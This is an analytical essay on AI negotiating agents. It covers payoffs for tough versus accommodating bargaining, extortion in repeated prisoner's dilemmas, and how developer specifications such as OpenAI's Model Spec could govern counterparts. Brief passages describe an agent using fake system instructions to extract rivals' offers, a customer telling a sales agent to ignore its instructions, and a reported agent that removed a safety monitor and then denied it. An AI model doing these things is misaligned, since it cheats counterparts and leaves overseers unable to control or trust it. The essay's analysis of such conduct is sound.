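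Vaccaro thinks AI agents could either reduce or increase inequality, 凤凰网 reports. A good agent could skillfully represent people who could never afford a professional negotiator. But if mainly wealthy people and firms use the best agents, those agents will add to their existing advantage. The results of Project Deal suggest that telling a cheap agent to be tougher is a poor substitute for using a better one.

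### What one bargain leaves out

Aggressive agents sometimes secured strong terms but were also more likely to reach an impasse in the competition that Vaccaro and colleagues ran, according to MIT Sloan's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, found that language models tend to make concessions by default, so telling them to be firmer may sometimes correct a weakness. How firm an agent should be depends on how much its user would lose if the negotiation failed.

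Suppose the furniture maker buys a load of timber every week. The load is worth €160 to the firm and costs the supplier €100. An accommodating agent always gets it for €130, a gain of €30 for each side. A tough agent insists on €115, which would gain the firm €45, but the supplier accepts only with probability p. If the firm needs only one load, the tough agent does better on average when p is more than two thirds, because 45p is then more than 30.

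Now suppose that the supplier leaves for good after a failed negotiation, and that otherwise there is a probability δ of another deal. The tough agent's expected total V satisfies

V = p(45 + δV), so V = 45p/(1 − δp).

The accommodating agent expects 30/(1 − δ). The tough agent earns more only if

p > 2/(3 − δ).

| Chance of another deal | Share of deals a tough agent must close |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67% |
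| 50% | 80% |
| 80% | 91% |
| 90% | 95% |
| 98% | 99% |

In a weekly relationship with a 2% chance of ending, an agent that fails once in fifty negotiations is too tough. But if the supplier always comes back the next week, the threshold stays at two thirds however long the relationship lasts. Most suppliers are probably somewhere between these two cases. The experiments don't show where, because they mostly measured single bargains in which an impasse had no later consequences.

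Both Anthropic markets may also have hidden some effects of toughness, because employees of one company were trading cheap belongings with people they might see at lunch. A firm negotiating with a stranger over its main supply contract has more to gain from a hard bargain and may care less about seeming pleasant. Anthropic acknowledges that Project Deal wasn't especially competitive or adversarial. The effect could be larger in a real market, but a tough agent's counterparts would also have more reason to resist.

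### Why a good price is not evidence of extortion

At €115, the furniture maker gains three times as much as the supplier, but as with the used bicycle, that split isn't extortion in itself. A single price can't show how the agent would have responded if the supplier had acted differently.

Researchers could detect extortion by having the same agent play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against several counterparts and comparing the long-run average payoffs. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each strategy in the table produces average payoffs that lie on a straight line.

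| Agent's strategy | Change in agent's average when the counterpart's is 1 point higher | Payoff at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|
| Extortionate, factor 3 | 3 points higher | 1 |
| Tit for tat | 1 point higher | Any |
| ZDGTFT-2 (generous) | 2 points higher | 3 |
| Always defects | 4 points lower | 1 |
| Always cooperates | 1.5 points lower | 3 |

The line for constant defection slopes the other way because each time the counterpart cooperates, the defector gets 5 instead of 1 and the counterpart gets 0 instead of 1. Both the defector and the extortioner might look tough when they exploit a cooperative partner, but only the extortioner gives that partner a reason to cooperate.

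Testing the extortioner and the defector against tit for tat or constant defection does not distinguish them, because both players average 1 in every pairing. Testing them against a generous tit for tat that forgives one defection in three does, because that partner averages 1.54 against the extortioner and only 0.67 against the defector.

### An experiment on extortion in repeated dealings

A better experiment would separate price bargaining from conduct after the deal. Two principals who don't know each other would deal through agents for real money, with a 2% chance that the interaction ends after each round. In every round, the agents would first negotiate a price. The seller's agent would then choose whether to deliver full quality, and the buyer's agent would choose whether to pay on time. Each side would see the other's choice only afterwards. With suitable payoffs, this second stage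 is a prisoner's dilemma.

Researchers would randomly assign each agent a firm or accommodating approach to price, and a reciprocal, generous or extortionate disposition for the second stage. A program would choose each second-stage move using the four probabilities for the assigned disposition, and a language model would handle the conversation. Telling the model to "extort" wouldn't be enough, since the models that Pal and colleagues tested always defected when told to exploit the other agent. Using the same model within each comparison would prevent differences in ability from being mistaken for differences in disposition.

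The experiment needs to control the agents' manner separately from their strategy. Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, propose setting an agent's warmth and dominance at chosen levels, checking them with personality tests and human ratings, and holding them steady over many encounters. This method would allow a friendly extortioner and a blunt one to be tested against the same counterparts. It could also help answer questions that Vaccaro and Curhan leave open, such as whether the benefits of warmth build up as trust grows, and whether the early gains from dominance shrink as counterparts become resentful. They warn that a step from 60 to 70 on a warmth or dominance scale may not equal a step from 70 to 80. They also warn that results may differ between models, so the experiment would have to use several.

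Each agent would first meet scripted counterparts, to check whether its disposition works as intended, and then people and language models that can adapt, some of whom can also leave for another partner. The main outcome should be the principal's total earnings over the whole relationship, including the rounds lost when a partner leaves. Average earnings per completed deal would overstate how well the tough agents do. Drawing the relationship lengths in advance and using the same set for every disposition, much as Axelrod did in his second tournament, would keep a few unusually long relationships from deciding the result.

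In a final stage, the principals would see what each disposition had earned and choose again. *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, by Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, analyses this kind of choice as a game in its own right, estimating what each negotiating agent earns against the others and looking for equilibria. If extortion earned more than reciprocity at first but lost its advantage once the other side could choose its agents in response, a principal would have little reason to ask for it. Firmness over price could still be profitable in the same experiment, because a supplier that accepts €115 has at least agreed to it and will be paid.

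## What developers' specifications say, and how a rule could be written

Developers can't wait for an experiment like that, because their agents already deal with one another. Some developers publish a specification that describes how their models should behave. A rule about how to treat other agents would fit there, because it would apply to every user's agent at once.

OpenAI released the latest version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In September, Microsoft published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*, describes the draft as a 37-page document about human control that Microsoft plans to use in developing models from 2027. The Model Spec is relevant to agents already in use, and several of its principles affect how they should treat their counterparts.

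### OpenAI's five values at the loading dock

Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists OpenAI's values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI wrote them for everything its models do, from essays to code, so it isn't obvious what they mean for a booking agent.

OpenAI treats faithfulness to the user as fundamental. An agent should work out what its user wants, but *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The furniture maker's agent may therefore argue that a feud with the printer isn't worth it. If the firm still wants to retaliate, the agent can't secretly forgive the printer, even if it expects the firm to be grateful later.

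According to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, the model should not turn a request made in one context into a standing preference unless the user says so. For example, an agent told to "be tough with the timber supplier this week" should not take that as an instruction to be tough at the dock.

Harm minimization includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected. Neither description is limited to the user, so both appear to cover the printer, the potter who depends on leftover hours, and the people who buy lamps. An agent can foresee that a padded request will keep the printer's lorries waiting and that a low price will leave a supplier poorer. But the values don't specify how large a gain for the user justifies a given loss to someone else.

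Social and professional norms, which OpenAI treats as part of care, settle some of these cases. Neighbours who share a dock expect each other to book it honestly, while buyers and sellers expect some haggling. The norm is less clear for an agent that cooperates most of the time and defects just often enough to keep three quarters of the gains.

Mowshowitz found that OpenAI also moved the principle of controlling and communicating side effects from root level, which users cannot override, to user level, which they can override with an explicit instruction. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but it may make little practical difference because the 2025 version already let users agree to side effects in advance. The root level still covers violations of law, so a user might be able to accept the potter's lost hours but could not authorise an illegal price agreement.

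Newsroom America describes honesty as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. If this applies to everyone the model deals with, an agent can't tell the printer that its firm needs eight hours when it needs four, but it can still keep its principal's secrets. Cornelißen describes a principle that information suitable for a private answer may not belong in a message to others. In Cornelißen's example, the model must not reveal a user's pregnancy in a draft to her colleagues. A user's walk-away price seems to deserve similar protection. The agent could then decline to name the price but could not lie about it, which would be stricter than the rule for American lawyers.

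Mowshowitz criticises many of the new examples because their answers are obvious, so they teach little about difficult cases. Repeated dealings produce many difficult cases, such as when a printer in financial trouble asks for more than it needs in its fifth request of the year. Faithfulness may be a reason to retaliate and care a reason to be patient, and a list of values leaves the agent to choose between them.

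### Commands, evidence and offers from other agents

The specification is more definite about who can give an agent orders. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the version of October 2025, ranks instructions by their source:

| Level | Who can override it |
|---|---|
| Root | Nobody through a message to the model |
| System | OpenAI |
| Developer | OpenAI or the business that builds the application |
| User | The user, explicitly |
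| Guideline | The user, explicitly or through context |
| Output from tools, and quoted text | Has no authority to begin with |

Higher levels can also override everything below them. Mowshowitz reports that the 2026 version leaves this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged.

A message from the printer's agent would usually reach the furniture maker's agent as tool output or quoted text, so any command in it has no force unless someone with authority has delegated that authority. This rule is the right defence against messages disguised as system instructions, which one negotiating agent used to extract its counterparts' offers.

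The agent can still use the message as evidence. If the printer's agent writes that its request timed out, the furniture maker's agent can check that excuse against the booking log. It can also accept an offer that benefits its user. The ranking therefore doesn't protect against collusion, since a rival shop that wants to keep lamp prices high can propose a profitable deal without commanding anything.

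The ranking works differently for an agent that serves the public. When a car dealer builds a sales agent, the dealer has the authority of a developer, and its customers write to the agent as users. In one of OpenAI's examples, a customer tells such an agent to ignore its instructions and sell a car for $1, and the agent should decline. Here the developer is the principal and the user is the counterpart, so a rule that told every agent to favour its "user" over its counterpart would make no sense for this agent. The rule should therefore refer to the principal.

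Even a trusted relationship needs some checks. OpenAI asks the model to consider how trustworthy a counterparty is before acting through a tool. In an example Cornelißen gives from the 2026 version, an agent pays bills automatically but asks its user first if the recipient's bank details have changed. The same approach would suit the dock, where the agent would handle ordinary bookings alone and ask its user about an unusual one that could be expensive.

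### Punishment for the user and punishment for everyone

In the 2025 version, OpenAI also requires an agent and its user to share a clear scope of autonomy. The scope covers which goals the agent may pursue, what it may spend or disrupt, and when it must stop and ask. It expires after a set time, and the agent then needs a new scope. The agent may not exceed the scope even if doing so seems to be in the user's best interest.

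For the furniture maker, a scope might read: "Handle the weekly bookings. Overlook padded requests up to a total loss of 9 points a year. Ask before ending the arrangement." Once the agent reached the cap, it would need permission to forgive again, even if forgiving seemed sensible. Deception also needs explicit authorisation, so an instruction to get good slots wouldn't allow the agent to pad its own requests.

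Within the scope, actions should be proportionate, easy to reverse where possible, and disrupt people who aren't users as little as possible. These principles don't mention retaliation, but they favour tit for tat over Grim, which can't be reversed. They also favour taking hours from the printer rather than the potter.

A separate OpenAI principle, "No other objectives", bars the model from pursuing any goal that its instructions don't entail, such as earning revenue for OpenAI or enforcing laws or morality. The model may consider such things only as a means of doing what it has been asked to do.

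Retaliation against the printer can pass this test, because it protects the furniture maker's future bookings. Punishing someone for cheating others is harder to justify. Suppose a timber supplier has cheated several other firms. An honest deal with it would gain the furniture maker 30, being cheated would lose it 100, and a safe supplier offers a gain of 20. If the chance of being cheated is x, the risky deal is worth

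30(1 − x) − 100x = 30 − 130x,

which is less than 20 when x is above 1/13, or about 8%. If the supplier's record suggests a higher chance than that, the agent should refuse to deal with it for the furniture maker's sake.

Now suppose the supplier agrees to wait for payment until the furniture maker has inspected the timber, which removes the risk. The deal is worth 30, and refusing it would cost the furniture maker 10. The only remaining reason to refuse is to discourage the supplier from cheating other people, and the agent may not choose that purpose on its own. The furniture maker may choose it and order a boycott. A developer could also write a duty to discourage cheating into its specification, where users could see it.

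The same restriction applies to kindness. OpenAI tells the model never to act directly to benefit humanity unless someone has instructed it to, so an agent can't forgive the printer just to increase cooperation among agents. It also can't decide on its own to give up a user's profit to protect the reputation of OpenAI's models. A developer that wants its agents to show restraint for the sake of its other users has to write that as a rule.

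OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* defends a related choice, which is not to train models to decide which instructions to obey by OpenAI's own view of what is good for society. If it did, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". There is also a practical reason, since a false report about one firm could mislead thousands of agents that run on the same model.

The ban has a drawback. Punishing cheats benefits everyone, but the burden falls on the punisher, so agents that serve only their own principals will punish too little. A marketplace could make up for this by publishing reviews and suspending dishonest sellers after a hearing. Where such a marketplace exists, at least, that seems safer than letting each agent decide whether to punish.

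### What Anthropic reportedly asked the lawyers

Lawyers have long had to serve a client without being free to do anything the client wants. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing two unnamed people with knowledge of the matter, that Anthropic had been consulting law firms about this. According to a summary of the report in *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026), Anthropic wants to understand how lawyers press a client's case while respecting that the outcome should be reasonable. The uses it has in mind range from haggling over goods to customer service disputes and pay negotiations.

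An unnamed person close to the company said Anthropic had explored having users sign a document confirming the agent's mandate and the rules it must follow. The person said the company was also considering how often an agent should consult its user, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". Anthropic declined to comment, so none of this is confirmed policy.

A signed mandate would help with consent, because users would learn the limits on an agent before relying on it. If the other side could see the mandate and the user couldn't easily change it, it could also serve as the kind of commitment Schelling described.

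How often the agent should ask depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose the time the furniture maker spends answering a question is worth half a point. If the agent is 90% sure that the firm would forgive a padded request, and a wrong guess would lose 3 points, deciding alone loses 0.3 points on average, so the agent shouldn't ask. Ending the dock arrangement could lose about 100 points, so even a 1% doubt justifies a question. Asking too often is also risky because, as OpenAI points out, people who have to confirm trivial steps may get used to approving everything.

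The right amount of suspicion depends on the counterpart's record. Suppose 5% of counterparts are cheats who pad half their requests at random, and the other 95% are honest but pad 2% of theirs by accident. If a stranger pads its very first request, the chance that it is a cheat is

(0.05 × 0.5)/(0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.02) ≈ 57%.

If it pads a request after ten honest weeks, the chance is only about 0.2%. An agent that reacted the same way in both cases would be either too trusting of strangers or too suspicious of old partners. The calculation assumes that cheats don't wait. A cheat could behave well for ten weeks to earn trust, so the agent should still limit how much it can lose in any one week.

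### Four ways to write the rule

A developer deciding what to say about counterparts has four main options. It can say nothing and rely on general values and training. It can give users a setting, for instance from "cooperative" to "tough". It can write a fair default that users may override within limits. Or it can fix one disposition for everyone.

The table shows what each rule would probably lead an agent to do in three awkward cases. An agent following the fair default here cooperates first, retaliates and sometimes forgives, and one with the fixed disposition does the same without exceptions.

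| Rule | The user orders extortion | The counterpart defects by mistake | A rival shop proposes high prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Tries to comply, perhaps by always defecting | Depends on the model | Declines an illegal agreement but may keep prices high anyway |
| User's setting | Complies | Depends on the user | May accept if set to "cooperative" |
| Fair default with limits | Declines that part of the order | Forgives up to a cap, then asks | Declines and tells the user |
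| Fixed disposition | Declines | Responds alike in every relationship | Cooperates with the rival |

OpenAI's levels of authority show how to build a default with limits. The default belongs at user level, where only an explicit instruction can override it. At guideline level, a phrase such as "get me the best deal you can" might be enough to override it. The limits have to go above user level so that users can't override them too.

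### When the user orders extortion

If the specification doesn't cover exploiting other agents, faithfulness to the user gives the agent a strong reason to obey an order to do so. But the order may not get the user what they want. Language models told to exploit another agent have tended to defect constantly, which would be as hostile as extortion but wouldn't earn the user its profits.

A setting would at least make the choice visible, but it shouldn't be a sliding scale. In the experiment in which people reported die rolls through a machine, they cheated far more with a dial between accuracy and profit than with written rules. A user who wants an extortionate agent should have to describe the behaviour in words.

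A developer can prevent extortion with one rule: *do not defect after a round in which both sides cooperated.* After such a round, each player has gained 2 points more than it would have from mutual defection. An extortionate agent with factor χ aims for a gain χ times its counterpart's, so it has fallen short by 2χ − 2 points. This shortfall is positive for any χ above 1, and the agent can make it up only by sometimes defecting in the next round. An agent that follows the rule therefore can't be extortionate. Tit for tat, Grim and the generous strategies all follow it.

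The limit is also easy to check. After a round of mutual cooperation, the factor-3 strategy defects with probability 2/13, so a tester who observes 18 such rounds has a 95% chance of seeing it defect at least once. Milder extortion would take longer to detect, and the tester would have to allow for accidental defections.

Declining the order costs the furniture maker a little if the printer would have yielded, and saves it more if the printer would have held out. The agent should decline openly, but it could still bargain over price as hard as the user liked.

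A user may reasonably object that extortion of this kind can be legal and honest, and that it leaves the counterpart no worse off than mutual defection would. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI keeps firm limits only where they are needed to protect people. By that standard, a developer might allow extortion when a user explicitly asks for it. The better argument for a limit is that extortion harms the model's other users, though this matters mostly for a widely used assistant.

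### When the counterpart defects by mistake

If the specification is silent, the user gets whatever rate of forgiveness the model happens to have, which varies widely between models.

Suppose the printer's agent, which itself forgives one defection in three, pads a request by accident. The table shows each firm's average total loss before cooperation resumes, assuming no further errors.

| Furniture maker's agent | Furniture maker loses | Printer loses |
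|---|---|---|
| Also forgives one defection in three | 3 | 0 |
| Never forgives (tit for tat) | 3 | 3 |

The printer's agent eventually ends the feud, so the furniture maker loses nothing by being strict and has no reason to choose a forgiving setting. But if both firms reason this way, their tit-for-tat agents will keep the feud going. A forgiving default helps because many users will probably never change it.

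A fixed disposition avoids this too, but no single rate of forgiveness suits every relationship. Suppose successful padding is worth 5.5 to the printer instead of 5. The highest safe rate of forgiveness then falls from 1/3 to 1/6. An agent that always forgave 30% of defections would invite exploitation, because the printer would gain 2.5 points from each defection and lose only 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 on average. A developer that wants a fixed rule should fix the formula for the safe rate and let the agent estimate the payoffs. Those estimates may be wrong, which is a reason to stay well under the limit.

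### When a rival proposes high prices

Suppose the agent for one lamp shop writes to the other, "I'll stay at 8 if you do." Under OpenAI's specification, the other agent should refuse, because the root-level rules cover violations of law. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has also added a rule against using delegation to get around such restrictions, so the agent may not hand its prices to a shared tool that would keep both shops at 8.

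The case is harder when the rival sends no message and just raises its price to 8 and waits. Matching the increase may well be legal, and both shops would profit at the buyers' expense. If the specification doesn't cover this case, the agent has a reason to match the price out of loyalty to its user, and a vague duty of care not to.

A user setting could make matters worse. The same "cooperative" option that prevents padded requests at the dock would keep lamp prices high, and a shopkeeper might choose it out of decency. An agent with a fixed cooperative disposition would also keep prices high, even if the shopkeeper chose nothing. The developer therefore has to address whom the cooperation harms before writing anything about reciprocity.

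With a limit against rewarding or punishing competitors' prices, the agent would charge 7 in both cases. If it had received a proposal, it would decline and tell the shopkeeper. Replying "agreed" and then undercutting the rival would earn 300 for a week, but the agent shouldn't do it because it would be a lie. Under the 2025 ban on enforcing the law, it also shouldn't report the rival to the authorities on its own initiative. The shopkeeper can decide whether to do that.

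This limit needs to rank above the user's instructions. If it were a default that users could override, a shopkeeper could remove the buyers' protection by writing "match the competition at 8."

### Checking that agents follow the rule

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec. Constantin reports that shortly before the new version appeared, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. A developer that writes a rule about counterparts should therefore test whether its agents follow it. For example, if an agent never defects in 300 rounds that follow mutual cooperation, the developer can be about 95% confident that it defects less than 1% of the time in that setting.

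Outside checks would give counterparts more reason to trust the result. According to Colliander, Anthropic's researchers compared agents with human representatives, noting that American stockbrokers must look for the best available price and that brokers and advisers must pass licensing exams. The researchers suggest that agents may need a similar certificate and a test of whether they have understood their clients. A certificate could also cover how the agent treats the other side.

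Shared wording would make such tests easier to compare and help counterparts recognise when a small developer's agents are showing restraint. OpenAI has placed the Model Spec in the public domain, so, as Cornelißen points out, even teams that don't use OpenAI's models can adapt the text for their own rules.
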